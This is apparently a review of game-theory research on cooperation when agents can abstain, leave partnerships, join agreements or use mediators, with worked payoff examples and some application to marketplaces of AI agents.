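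Loners also have to earn more than defectors who meet only other defectors. This holds if joining the hunt means giving up a day's work in the garden. It fails if a defector can tend the garden all day and still collect a share of the meat, because loners then have no advantage that would let them displace defectors. If the hunters share their catch with the whole camp, an agent that stays at home gets L plus some of the meat, and punishers who fine only participants would never fine this free-rider.

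Abstainers may also affect the public good. *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2025) models games in which each abstainer adds a unit to the pot or takes one out. It uses the same group size, fines and r as the table, but a different imitation rule. When abstainers had no effect on the pot, punishers prevailed 86% of the time.

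With L = 1 and each abstainer removing a unit, the figure fell to 13%, and the population spent 85% of its time in abstention. Two contributors in a group with three abstainers then earn only 0.5 each, less than the abstainers' payoff, L. When each abstainer instead added a unit and L was 0.5, defectors prevailed all the time. Two defectors in a group with three abstainers share 3 units and get 1.5 each, three times what the abstainers get, so abstainers can't displace them. At L = 1, abstainers earned enough to displace defectors, and punishers prevailed 88% of the time.

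### When every type can punish

The models above allow only contributors to punish. In experiments, however, some people punish those who contribute, which researchers call antisocial punishment. Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The evolution of anti-social punishment in optional public goods games*, reanalysed the first round of an experiment run in 16 cities, before anyone had been punished and could want revenge. In five cities, they found no significant difference between how often people punished those who had contributed less than themselves and how often people punished everyone else.

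Rand and Nowak then let all agents punish, and let any type of agent be fined. Each agent cooperates, defects or abstains, and either punishes or doesn't punish each of the three types (cooperators, defectors and loners), which makes 24 strategies. They calculated the outcome for 100,000 random combinations of r, L, the fine and the cost of punishing. Cooperators (including those who punish) made up 34% of the population on average without punishment, and 87% when only cooperators could punish and only defectors could be fined. With all 24 strategies, the average fell back to 34%, and cooperators made up less than half of the population in more than 98% of the combinations.

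Fines protect loners and defectors just as well as they protect cooperators. With the payoffs used above, a single cooperator in a group with four loners who punish cooperators gets L = 1, because there is no game with only one participant, and is then fined four times. It ends at −3, and each loner ends at 0.7. The cooperator is unlikely to last until a second one appears, so cooperators fail to replace loners. Defectors can protect themselves from loners in the same way. A loner among four defectors who punish loners also ends at −3, and each defector ends at −0.3. The population still cycles between the three moves, but each type now holds out longer against the type that would otherwise replace it.

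Strong fines therefore don't help cooperation in this model. In a sample of 5,000 parameter combinations, the average fine was 7.45, but it was 0.11 among the combinations where cooperators made up more than 65% of the population. High cooperation also required a large r.

Rand and Nowak looked for evidence that people who decline a game will pay to punish those who play. They ran two online experiments in which people played an optional game and then a compulsory one. In the first, people who had opted out of the optional game contributed about 20 of their 40 cents in the compulsory one, and the others contributed about 31. In the second, which had 196 participants, those who had opted out spent nearly twice as much as the rest on punishing people who had contributed at least as much as they themselves had. They did this punishing in the compulsory game, where they were participants like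 everyone else, so the experiments do not show that people who stay out of a game would pay to punish those in it.

García and Traulsen (2012), in *Leaving the loners alone*, replied that cooperation returns, even with antisocial punishment, if loners can neither punish nor be punished. The arithmetic above suggests why. Cooperators and punishers can again spread among loners, because loners cannot fine them. Loners can again displace defectors, because nobody can fine loners. Defectors may still punish contributors, but this does not protect them from loners. Punishers can fine the defectors who would otherwise replace them, and no other type has such a defence.

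Both parts of the condition matter. If loners could fine others without being fined, they could still keep cooperators out, and the population would tend to get stuck in abstention. If loners could be fined but could not fine anyone, defectors could persist.

### Leaving the fines to an institution

Another way to rule out antisocial punishment is to have an institution punish instead of the agents. In *The take-it-or-leave-it option allows small penalties to overcome social dilemmas* (Sasaki, Brännström and colleagues, 2012), an institution fines defectors, and everyone who joins the game pays an entrance fee. Participants therefore can't avoid paying for enforcement, and no agent can fine a cooperator. Sasaki and colleagues assume that such an institution exists and ask how large its penalties have to be.

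The institution sets aside an amount I per participant and divides the total among the defectors as fines. Contributing costs c, and the multiplied contribution goes entirely to the other participants. A lone defector in a group of n is fined n × I and would do better by cooperating if this exceeds c, so an I just above c/n is enough to protect a population of cooperators. In a group where everyone defects, each agent is fined only I, and switching to cooperation is worthwhile only if I exceeds c. With n = 5 and c = 1, the two thresholds are 0.2 and 1.

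Between these thresholds, a compulsory game keeps whichever behaviour is already common. A majority of defectors therefore persists, even though the same penalty would sustain cooperation if it were already common. When agents can decline to play, defectors earn less than those who stay out, so the population moves to abstention, and from there small random changes eventually lead it to full cooperation. Any I above 0.2 is then enough to reach full cooperation from any starting mix, though the population may swing widely between the three strategies on the way.

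The saving is large if the participants pay for enforcement. In an example with r = 3 and a basic entrance fee of 0.5, full cooperation leaves each agent with 1.3 when I is 0.2 and only 0.5 when I is 1. Rewards for cooperators, however, have to reach 1 per participant to produce full cooperation, whether or not agents can decline.

### Who is within reach of a fine

In a marketplace of AI agents, which model fits better depends on who can punish whom, for example with bad ratings. If only the parties to a deal can rate each other, the marketplace is close to García and Traulsen's version, since an agent that declines a deal can neither give nor receive a bad rating for it. If any agent can rate any other, it is closer to Rand and Nowak's. Agents that refuse joint tasks could then give bad ratings to those that accept them, and defectors could give bad ratings to agents that refuse to deal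 with them.

Letting agents escape punishment helps cooperation only if they do so by declining before play. In all these models, fines directly follow the game, so no defector can take its share and leave before being fined. If it could, the option to exit would weaken punishment. In Fowler's example, a defector saves 1 by not contributing and loses 2 if punished. If it escapes punishment 60% of the time, its expected loss is only 0.8, less than the 1 it saves, so it again gains by defecting.

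## Models of leaving an ongoing partnership

Two agents that play the Prisoner's Dilemma with each other repeatedly can punish without fines, by defecting in later rounds. If they play with Axelrod's payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0) and the partnership has a 90% chance of continuing after each round, an agent that defects on a cooperating partner gains 2 in that round. If the partner then defects for as long as they stay together, the defector gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round. There are nine later rounds on average, so the defector loses an average of 18.

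A right to leave has two opposite effects on this calculation. The victim can leave, so the defector can't exploit it a second time, but the defector can also leave before its partner retaliates. If an agent defects and leaves every round, always finds a new partner at once, and each new partner knows nothing about it and starts by cooperating, it earns 5 per round, while agents in cooperative partnerships earn 3.

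### Cooperating until exploited

Defectors did badly in the early simulations. *Rationality, Morality, and Exit* (Vanberg and Congleton 1992) describes tests of a program that never defects and leaves as soon as its opponent defects. The program succeeded against a variety of others, including Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. Vanberg and Congleton called it a "moral program" and argued that morality can be rational if one judges a general disposition instead of each separate act.

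*Exit, Anonymity and the Chances of Egoistical Cooperation*, by the EdK-Group, simulates a setting designed to favour hit-and-run defectors, who can always move on to a partner that knows nothing of their past. The setting was still highly unfavourable to uncooperative players, as Rudolf Schuessler had found in 1989.

*My Way or the Highway* (Joyce, Kennison et al., 2006) describes a tournament that used Axelrod's payoffs and eight strategies, with ten players each at the start. After each game either partner could leave, and the program then paired both at random with other single players, about whom they knew nothing. Each match lasted a fixed number of games, after which each strategy received players in proportion to its winnings. One strategy always defected and left after a single game. Another, MOTH, always cooperated and left only if its partner defected. Strategies that opened with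 defection did well in matches of fewer than about four games, while MOTH and others that opened with cooperation did well in matches of more than ten.

The length of a match matters because cooperators need time to find each other. Two cooperators who meet stay together and stop looking for partners. Hit-and-run defectors need a new partner after every game, so they increasingly meet each other and earn 1 instead of 5. In a short match, they can profit from cooperators before this happens.

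Leaving also did better than retaliating in most of these tournaments. When Joyce and colleagues introduced a few players of MOTH and of Tit for Tat into a population of six other strategies, MOTH ended up with about ten times as many players as Tit for Tat in matches of 10 or 20 games. But Tit for Tat was better at eliminating defectors. In a population where every other player either always cooperated or always defected, Tit for Tat eliminated the defectors once matches were longer than 20 games. MOTH never did, even in the longest matches, presumably because a defector whose partner leaves can exploit someone else.

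In the "Walk Away" model, which Athena Aktipis first published in 2004, agents move around to find partners. A cooperator that meets a defector moves to another location. It needs no memory and can't recognise defectors in advance. *Principles of cooperation across systems* (Aktipis, 2015) describes earlier models, including Vanberg and Congleton's, as more complex. Walk Away cooperators outperformed every other strategy in the simulation, including Tit for Tat. Defectors won only when finding a new partner took little effort.

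The biologists Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar had found the same effect of search costs, yet they concluded that mobility restricts cooperation. Aktipis attributes the disagreement partly to how partnerships end. In Enquist and Leimar's model, every pair broke up after a maximum time, so even two cooperators had to search again. In Aktipis's model, they could stay together until something disrupted the pair.

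Aktipis later extended the rule to groups that share a public good. Agents left any group with too few cooperators and wandered until they found another. Migrating defectors dominated at first, but cooperative groups lasted longer and eventually took over. This happened in most of the settings tested, provided that cooperators left groups where more than half the members defected.

### Defectors crowd the pool of singles

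Many of these tournaments also let agents retaliate, which makes it hard to tell how much leaving contributes by itself. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo (2014), in *Leave and let leave*, removed retaliation. Each agent either always cooperates or always defects, and can respond to its partner's behaviour only by staying or leaving. They call leaving in response to a partner's behaviour "conditional dissociation". Agents without a partner meet at random and know nothing about each other. Each agent has a fixed chance of dying in every round. Most newcomers copy successful strategies, and a few pick a strategy at random.

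With 400 agents and payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, cooperation nearly disappeared when agents lived for fewer than 8 rounds on average. When they lived for more than 30, most pairs cooperated. With an average lifespan of 20 rounds, the population could settle in either state and sometimes switched between them.

In the cooperative state, agents that cooperate and leave defectors coexist with defectors who change partners constantly. Izquierdo and colleagues derive a formula for the stable mix of the two in a large population where random changes of strategy are rare. With the payoffs of the worked example (T = 5) and a 90% chance that both partners survive a round, defectors make up about 24% of the population but 60% of the agents looking for a partner. A defector therefore meets a cooperator only two times in five and averages about 2.6 per round. Cooperators also average about 2.6, because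 they get nothing when they meet a defector but earn 3 per round once they find each other, for as long as the pair survives. About two thirds of all pairs cooperate.

A hit-and-run defector's payoff therefore falls well below 5 even if nobody recognises it. It loses by leaving a good partner because the pool already contains other defectors.

The formula overstates cooperation when random changes are common. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a lifetime of 20 rounds and 5% of newcomers choosing at random, 68% of pairs cooperated in the cooperative state, compared with a predicted 86%. Random changes also helped populations get out of universal defection. Cooperation emerged from every starting point if agents lived for at least 38 rounds when 5% of newcomers chose at random, or at least 182 rounds when 1% did.

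Izquierdo and colleagues had introduced conditional dissociation in 2010, in a more complex model where agents could also change their behaviour towards a partner they stayed with. According to Aktipis's summary, the model showed that moving away from defectors is more effective than cooperating conditionally.

### Making new partners wait

Cooperators can also make leaving less attractive by not cooperating with strangers straight away. *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara, 2008) studies a very large population whose members may use any strategy, however complicated. Agents without a partner again meet at random. They see everything that happens in their current partnership but nothing their partner did before it, and either partner can end the partnership after any round.

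Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara prove that this population has no equilibrium in which everyone cooperates in the first round, because a hit-and-run defector would then earn the highest possible payoff in every round. A population of hit-and-run defectors is an equilibrium, but newcomers could invade it by defecting in the first round, staying if the partner stays, and cooperating from the second round on. They would do as well as the hit-and-run defectors when matched with one, because both defect in the first round, and better when matched with each other.

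These newcomers use the simplest of the strategies that Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara call "trust-building". Two partners defect for k rounds, then cooperate for as long as the partnership lasts, and each leaves if the other deviates from this pattern. In the first k rounds, each partner learns only that the other is willing to stay. The initial defection is meant to make a new partnership worth less than an established one.

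Suppose an agent has served its k rounds and now considers defecting. It would gain T − R, or 2, and would have to start over with a stranger. In each of the next k rounds it would then get 1, where the old partnership would have paid 3. That difference counts only if the old partnership would have lasted until then, which has a probability of 0.9 for the next round, 0.81 for the one after, and so on. If the partnership would have ended anyway, the agent would have had to start over in any case. Cooperation therefore holds if

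T − R ≤ (R − P) × 0.9(1 − 0.9^k)/0.1

The right-hand side is the loss from starting over. The table also gives average earnings per round for an agent that cooperates after the waiting period and for one that waits, defects once and leaves.

| Waiting rounds (k) | Gain from defecting | Loss from starting over | Average if cooperating | Average if exploiting and leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
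| 1 | 2 | 1.80 | 2.80 | 2.89 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.42 | 2.62 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 2 | 4.88 | 2.46 | 1.85 |

With these payoffs, one waiting round is too few to deter cheating however long partnerships last, because the loss from it is always less than the 2 gained by cheating. Two rounds are enough whenever the chance of continuing is above about 62%. But everyone has to wait, including agents that never meant to cheat, which lowers average earnings from 3 to 2.62. The deterrent is also much weaker than when partners can't separate, in which case a defector loses 18.

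Agents can differ in how long they wait before cooperating. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara give an example with payoffs of 60, 55, 0 and −1 in which nearly nine in ten single agents cooperate immediately and the rest defect for one round first. The second type exploits the first when they meet, but the risk of meeting an exploiter gives partners of the same type a reason to stay together. Everyone averages about 54, compared with just under 50 if all agents waited one round. However, the temptation to defect must be small. With the payoffs in the table, agents that wait two rounds earn more than agents that wait one, whatever the mix, so the two types can't coexist in this way.

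The calculation simplifies several things that would matter in practice. It assumes that every agent finds a new partner immediately and at no cost, has one partner at a time, and already knows how long the waiting period is. It also allows only two moves, so partners can't begin with a small order and build up to larger ones.

The model also has no accidental defections. If an agent did defect by accident, its partner would leave under this rule, and both would have to start over, each losing the same 3.42. They would do better to continue as if nothing had happened. But if agents could count on being forgiven, the threat of leaving would no longer deter them from defecting.

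### The net effect on cooperation

The waiting period suggests that a right to leave is bad for cooperation, since partners can't cooperate from the start. *Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025) tested this by simulating the same repeated game with and without the option to leave. Populations of 100 agents evolved strategies from a very wide range. Agents were again matched at random and knew nothing about a new partner's past. Cooperating cost 1 and gave the partner a benefit of between 1 and 6, and the chance that a partnership continued ranged from 1% to 95%.

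For every combination of values, cooperation was at least as high with the option to leave as without it, and on average it was 42% higher. That average depends on the upper limit of the range of benefits, and the difference would have been larger with a maximum of 5 instead of 6.

Part of the difference comes from how populations escape universal defection. When everyone defects, an agent that defects and leaves earns the same as one that defects and stays, so leaving can spread by chance. Once it has, agents that defect once, then stay and cooperate, can invade, as in Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara's model. This can happen even when partnerships tend to be short. Without the option to leave, populations can escape only if partnerships last long enough for reciprocity to be worthwhile.

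The other part comes from sorting. Graser and colleagues compare two strategies that both wait one round and then cooperate. If the partner defects, one strategy leaves and the other defects for the rest of the partnership. In their main example, the benefit is 3 and a partnership has an 80% chance of continuing each round, so an agent in a population of either type earns 1.6 per round. A single permanent defector averages only 0.48 among retaliators, because its first victim stays and keeps defecting. Among leavers it averages 1.33, because each victim leaves and frees it to find another.

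But leavers also benefit from moving on, because they spend most of their time with each other, while a retaliator stays tied to any defector it meets. In this example, leavers earn more than permanent defectors once they make up about 5% of the population, whereas retaliators have to reach 12.5%. Leaving therefore punishes a rare defector less than retaliation does, but it makes it easier for a small number of cooperators to get established.

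### Records and the cost of starting again

All these models assume that new partners know nothing about each other. If new partners could see an agent's record, only agents that had defected would need to wait. Everyone else could cooperate from the first round and earn 3 throughout, instead of the 2.62 in the table.

*Voluntarily Separable Prisoner's Dilemma with Reference Letters* adds reference letters to Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara's model. Partners who have reached the cooperative phase can write them for each other. Nobody can verify what the letters say, but having one is enough to shorten the waiting period with a new partner, presumably because the holder must have completed one before.

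Charging agents a fee each time they start a new partnership can replace waiting, so that strangers cooperate at once. An agent that defects and leaves pays the fee for certain, while one that stays pays it next round only in the 10% of cases where the partnership ends anyway. A fee of 2.22 is enough to cancel the gain of 2 from defecting. Cooperators would average 2.78 per round, more than with two waiting rounds, and somebody would receive the fee, whereas nobody benefits from rounds of mutual defection.

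The search costs in Aktipis's model work like a fee for leaving, except that no one receives the payment. Khodarinova and Webb, in *Putting the Prisoner's Dilemma in Context*, find that the option to end an association improves the prospects for cooperation when the payoff for having no partner is neither too high nor too low.

Records work only if agents can't shed them. *The Social Costs of Cheap Pseudonyms*, by Friedman and Resnick, studies this problem on the internet, where people can easily take a new name. Because any newcomer might be a past cheater, established members treat all newcomers badly until they have "paid their dues". This is the same waiting period as before, but it applies to each new name instead of each new partnership. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with finite lives and occasional mistakes, no other equilibrium sustains significantly more cooperation.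 The loss of cooperation from distrusting newcomers is therefore largely unavoidable when agents can easily change names.

AI agents would make the problem worse, because an operator can start another copy of an agent under a new name within seconds. A bad record would stay with the discarded name while the same program kept trading. Copies could also trade with one another to build up good records, or write each other's reference letters. If dues attach to a name, an operator could have hundreds of spare names pay them in parallel and keep the names until they were needed. A waiting period within each partnership, as in Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara's model, is harder to get around, because an agent can't complete it before meeting the partner.

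Copies may weaken one motive for hit-and-run defection, though. In the models, an agent has one partner at a time, so it must give up the old one to exploit a new one. An operator with unlimited copies and willing partners doesn't have to give one up. Cooperating with a partner earns 3 per round for ten rounds on average, or 30 in total, while defecting earns 5 once. Hit-and-run would still be worthwhile where partners were scarce or most deals were one-offs.

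The lecture slides *Cheap Pseudonyms* discuss two remedies for free identifiers, which are charging for them and having participants commit to a single one. For AI agents, the charge would have to grow with the size of the deal. A $5 registration fee might deter an agent from cheating over a $65 bicycle repair, but hardly over a $10,000 order. A commitment would have to bind the person or firm behind the agent, since binding a single copy of the agent achieves little. Such a commitment would have been easy to arrange in Anthropic's staff marketplace, because every agent traded for a particular employee. In an open market, someone would have to check who runs each agent, and an operator without a history would still have to wait or pay.

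## Models in which those who stay out still benefit

In most of the models above, an agent that declines or leaves also gives up what the others produce. But staying out is free-riding when the benefit reaches everyone, as with the public list of fraudulent sellers, a fishery that others conserve, or a safety standard that others follow.

Abstention restored cooperation in Hauert's model in two steps, and neither works when loners can still read the list. Loners no longer displace defectors, because both earn the same. Smaller groups also don't make contributing worthwhile, because an agent gains the same from an hour spent checking sellers for a public list however many others decline.

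### An agreement among ten agents

Suppose ten agents each have one unit of effort, and each unit contributed to the list is worth 0.3 to every agent. Each agent ends up with 3 if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does. An agent that contributes gives up 1 and gets back 0.3 from its own contribution, so none will contribute alone.

Now suppose the agents can sign a binding agreement. Each first decides whether to join. The members then do whatever is best for them as a group, while the outsiders keep their units. Three members would get only 0.9 each by contributing, less than the 1 they already have, so they would keep their units too. Four members would contribute and get 1.2 each. The six outsiders would get the same 1.2 from those contributions and still have their own unit, for a total of 2.2.

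The agreement stops growing at four members. An outsider that joined would get 1.5 instead of 2.2. A member that left would get 1 instead of 1.2, because the remaining three would stop contributing. Economists call such an agreement stable, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. An agreement of all ten is not stable. A member that left it would get 3.7 instead of 3, because the other nine would still do better by continuing to contribute.

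The option to sign raises average earnings from 1 to 1.8, but the agents still miss 60% of the possible gain. A firm that ran four of the ten agents would contribute their units without any agreement, because each unit would bring its agents 1.2 in total. The other six agents would then free-ride on the firm.

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) gives the general rule for games of this kind, with countries as the players. The cost of contributing is divided by what one contribution returns to each player, and the stable size is the next whole number above the result. With a cost of 1 and a return of 0.3, the result is 3.33, so the stable size is four members. The table applies the rule to ten agents and other returns.

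| Return per unit to each agent | Stable size | Member gets | Outsider gets | Each gets if all contribute | Share of possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 10 | 1.10 | – | 1.10 | 100% |
| 0.15 | 7 | 1.05 | 2.05 | 1.50 | 70% |
| 0.30 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.20 | 3.00 | 40% |
| 0.60 | 2 | 1.20 | 2.20 | 6.00 | 20% |

Full cooperation among many players is stable only when there is little to gain from it. If contributions are very productive, two agents find it worthwhile to contribute by themselves, so nobody else has to join. Average earnings still rise as the return goes up (from 1.1 in the first row to 2 in the last), but they fall further behind what full cooperation would yield.

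*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) reached a pessimistic conclusion about treaties that no third party can enforce. Its simulations produced stable treaties with anything from two members to all countries, depending on the parameters, according to *Self-enforcing international environmental agreements revisited* (Rubio and Ulph, 2006). But the simulations allowed negative emissions. *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* (2013) notes that once emissions have to stay positive, the basic model never yields a stable treaty with more than three members.

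The link between large gains and small agreements is less secure. Karp and Sakamoto (2018), in *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements*, also consider a model in which each further cut in pollution costs more than the last. With the cost function that many papers use, a stable agreement has three members however harmful the pollution is. They add that other cost assumptions might overturn the pessimistic results.

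### Tasks that need a fixed number of contributors

The agreement is stable with four members because it needs all of them. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods*, studied a simpler version in which each player can make one fixed contribution and everyone benefits if enough players contribute. Suppose the list is useless until four agents have worked on it, is then worth 2 to every agent, and gains nothing from further work. Having four contributors is stable, and here it is also efficient, because a fifth would waste its unit.

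Nobody contributing is also an equilibrium, since a single contributor would lose its unit and gain nothing. Refunding contributions when the total falls short removes this risk, but Palfrey and Rosenthal found that, among equilibria in which players don't randomise, refunds preserve all the existing ones and can add more. For example, with a refund, it is an equilibrium for two agents to pledge and eight not to, because the two lose nothing by keeping their pledges and no single newcomer could bring the total to four.

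The efficient result depends on the task being all-or-nothing. In the original ten-agent game, a fifth agent would give up 1 to produce a benefit worth 3 to the group, but none joins. *The Possibility of Efficient Provision of a Public Good* (Shinohara, 2007) finds that when a group can produce only one unit of a public good, some equilibrium is always efficient. When it can produce up to two, efficient equilibria may not exist, and they become rarer as the efficient outcome requires more participants.

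### Rules that work only if everyone takes part

From the 1970s, economists designed rules under which self-interested people would pay for the efficient amount of a public good. In one widely studied kind, named after Erik Lindahl, each participant pays a share of the cost that matches how much it values the good. These rules seemed to solve free-riding in theory, but Saijo and Yamato (1999) pointed out in *A Voluntary Participation Game with a Non-excludable Public Good* that economists had assumed everyone would participate. They added a first stage in which each agent decides whether to take part.

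Saijo and Yamato (2008), in *Voluntary Participation in the Design of Non-excludable Public Goods Provision Mechanisms*, give an example with two agents. If both take part, the first pays 2 and the second pays 3, which produces 5 units of the public good. If the first agent stays out, the second still chooses to pay 3. The first agent then saves 2 and loses only about 1.0 in benefits from the drop from 5 units to 3. If the second agent stays out instead, it saves 3 and loses about 2.7. Each therefore prefers to stay out if the other takes part, even though the rule works as intended among those who accept it.

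Saijo and Yamato prove that with the preferences in this example, no Lindahl rule can make everyone want to take part, whatever the number of agents. With another common type of preferences, small groups sometimes succeed, but the incentive to take part disappears as the group grows.

An agent has no reason to take part if it thinks its absence will go unnoticed. It prefers to stay in only if it expects enough others to drop out with it. For identical agents with the preferences in the example, that means at least 6 of the other 9 in a group of ten, and at least 63 of the other 99 in a group of a hundred.

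Bargaining has the same problem. According to the Coase theorem, people who can make and enforce agreements at no cost will bargain to an efficient outcome. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that if bargaining is truly voluntary, people must first decide separately whether to take part, and only those who do can bargain. In their model of a public good, outcomes range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient.

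In the ten-agent game, four agents have to join and six have to stay out, but the agents are identical and nothing determines which ones join. If they decide at the same time and each joins with the same probability, the only probability above zero at which none would want to change is about 14%. Four or more then join only about 4% of the time, and average earnings are 1.03, barely above the 1 they would earn with no agreement.

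*Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) mentions the objection that Dixit and Olson's game has efficient equilibria and that it is unclear why people could not coordinate on one. Dixit and Olson answer that the efficient equilibrium does not survive even very small transaction costs. The four-member agreement is similarly fragile. A member is only 0.2 better off than with no agreement, so a joining cost above 0.2 would break it up.

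Having agents decide in turn would settle who joins, but it rewards those who refuse first. If the ten agents make final decisions one after another, the first six refuse and the last four have to join, because without them there would be no agreement. McEvoy's *Not It* studies the incentive to opt out of coalitions that do not need everyone. The problem might be worse among software agents, since an agent able to publish an irrevocable refusal within milliseconds would have a reason to do so before the others had considered joining.

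### Agreements that take effect only if enough agents join

The obvious remedy is to require a minimum number of signatories. If the agreement takes effect only when all ten agents sign, each gets 3 if everyone signs and 1 if anyone refuses, so nobody gains by staying out. With any minimum from four to ten, members don't gain by leaving when just enough agents have signed. For example, with a minimum of eight, the eight members get 2.4 each and would get 1 if one of them left, while the two outsiders get 3.4 each.

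For this to work, the agents must abandon the agreement when the minimum isn't met. If nine agents sign and the tenth refuses, the nine get 1 each by giving up and 2.7 each by signing a new agreement without it. An agent that expects the others to sign a new agreement will refuse. Software could easily hold the contributions and return them unless all ten arrive, but that would not stop nine agents from starting again with a lower minimum. The nine would have to rule out a second agreement in advance, and the tenth would have to believe them.

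A minimum of ten also lets any agent block the agreement, either by accident or to get a better deal. If each agent fails to respond 5% of the time, the agreement fails 40% of the time. Lowering the minimum to eight only partly solves this, because two agents then have a reason to stay out on purpose, and the agreement again needs every one of the remaining eight.

Minimum-participation clauses are common in treaties, but Barrett observes that most treaties end up with more parties than their clause requires, whereas nobody in the ten-agent game would join beyond the minimum. He takes the extra participation as a sign that most such clauses help countries coordinate and do little to deter free-riding.

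### Repeated chances to join

Two agents in a lasting partnership can punish each other by withholding cooperation. In a larger group, withholding it from one free-rider means withholding it from everyone. Suppose one of ten agents skips a round and then, to make amends, contributes alone for a round while the others hold back. The others get 1.3 each, but would get 3 each by forgiving it at once. They would all prefer to forgive, so the threat to punish isn't credible. In a group of four, they would get 1.3 each by punishing and 1.2 by forgiving, so the threat is credible.

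Barrett proves that if players can always renegotiate in this way, full cooperation in the repeated game is possible only up to a certain group size, however patient the players are. With the payoffs used here, that size is four, the same as in the one-off agreement. Larger groups could cooperate if they could make a commitment to punish that held even when every member wanted to drop it.

Karp and Sakamoto reach a more hopeful result by letting any agent end the existing agreement at the start of each round. If one does, a new agreement forms at random from among the stable ones. Their formula implies that, in the ten-agent game, an agreement of all ten can last if agents value a payoff in the next round at more than 70% of the same payoff now.

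An agent that leaves the ten gains 0.7 straight away. The other nine then dissolve the agreement and everyone negotiates again, perhaps ending up with an agreement of only four. But each of the nine could get 2.7 by carrying on, so they dissolve the agreement only if new negotiations are likely enough to bring back all ten. If that is too likely, the deserter loses very little by leaving. When agents value the next round at 90% of the current one, the chance has to be between about 23% and 59% to keep all ten in. Karp and Sakamoto call this belief "sober optimism".

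The agents therefore need patience and a shared belief within the right range. If they all expect every negotiation to end with four members, the nine who remain after one leaves will always carry on, so leaving is safe and an agreement of ten never forms. In this example, that pessimistic belief is self-fulfilling however patient the agents are. Agents built on the same language model might be more likely to share a belief, but it could just as well be the pessimistic one.

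Asking less of members may also help an agreement attract them. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) finds that an agreement can be large and grow over time when members cooperate only partially. Each member then contributes less than would be best for the group, so high membership does not by itself mean a high level of cooperation.

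### Benefits kept for members

If only members could read the list of fraudulent sellers, an outsider would get 1 whatever the members did. A fifth agent would then get 1.5 by joining and a sixth would get 1.8, so agents would keep joining until all ten were members and got 3 each. This restores the earlier models' condition that outsiders do not benefit from what members do, but members must be able to exclude outsiders and must not let them in later.

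Ellingsen and Paltseva illustrate the second requirement with two families on an island who both want an electricity cable. Together they would pay 32 for the better of two cables, which is worth 24 to each, so each would gain 8. If one family refuses to take part, the other buys a cheaper cable for 25, worth 20 to each family, and then has an incentive to sell access for 10. The buyer gains 5 and the family that refused gains 10. If the buyer could commit never to sell access, refusing would bring no gain, because neither family would buy a cable alone.

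The two-family result assumes that a family that refuses to take part cannot be won over by an early offer and makes none itself. Paltseva and Ellingsen later model contract negotiations in *Confining the Coase Theorem* and find that two players always reach an efficient outcome, even when participation is voluntary. With more than two players, in some cases every equilibrium is inefficient because some players abstain to free-ride on the agreements of others.

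When a benefit such as a clean atmosphere cannot be kept from anyone, members can withhold something else from outsiders. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, restricts trade between members and non-members. Barrett contrasts it with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which had no such deterrent. In the ten-agent game, an outsider facing four or more members gains exactly 0.7 by not joining, so any members-only benefit worth more than 0.7 would bring everyone in.

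Withholding trade usually hurts the members too, so outsiders may doubt that members will do it. Barrett (2008) warns in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that trade restrictions strong enough to matter may lack both credibility and legitimacy. The operator of a marketplace for AI agents could require agents to join a safety standard before trading there, which would make joining worthwhile if access were worth more than 0.7 to each agent. But the operator would have to turn away paying customers, and an agent that could trade equally well on another marketplace would lose nothing by refusing to join.

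## Models of optional mediators and arbitrators

Mediators, which act for agents that delegate to them, and arbitrators, which settle disputes afterwards, can support cooperation even when agents are free to ignore them. A marketplace operator, by contrast, can pressure agents to join by shutting out those that refuse.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma with a mediator

In *Strong mediated equilibrium*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009) studied mediators that agents can choose not to use. Suppose two agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If both agents delegate, the mediator cooperates for both. If only one delegates, the mediator defects for that agent. The option to delegate adds a row and a column to the payoff matrix.

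| | Cooperate | Defect | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Delegate** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Delegating gives an agent the same payoff as defecting if the other agent cooperates (3) or defects (1), and a higher payoff if the other agent delegates (2 instead of 1). It also gives a higher payoff than cooperating, whatever the other agent does. So if both delegate, neither gains by switching. Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009), in *Mediators in position auctions*, call an outcome that agents reach this way a mediated equilibrium. This one is also "strong", meaning that the two agents couldn't both do better by switching together. Tennenholtz, in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations*, gives the same rule with payoffs of 4, 0, 6 and 1.

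Delegating protects an agent from defectors and still allows it the full payoff from mutual cooperation, whereas abstaining gives it only L. The protection depends on the mediator defecting on behalf of a lone delegator. If the mediator always cooperated, a lone delegator facing a defector would get 0.

### Why everyone may still defect

If the other agent is certain to defect, delegating and defecting both give a payoff of 1, so neither agent gains by switching alone. Universal defection therefore remains an equilibrium, as Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoopEval* before testing mediators with language-model agents.

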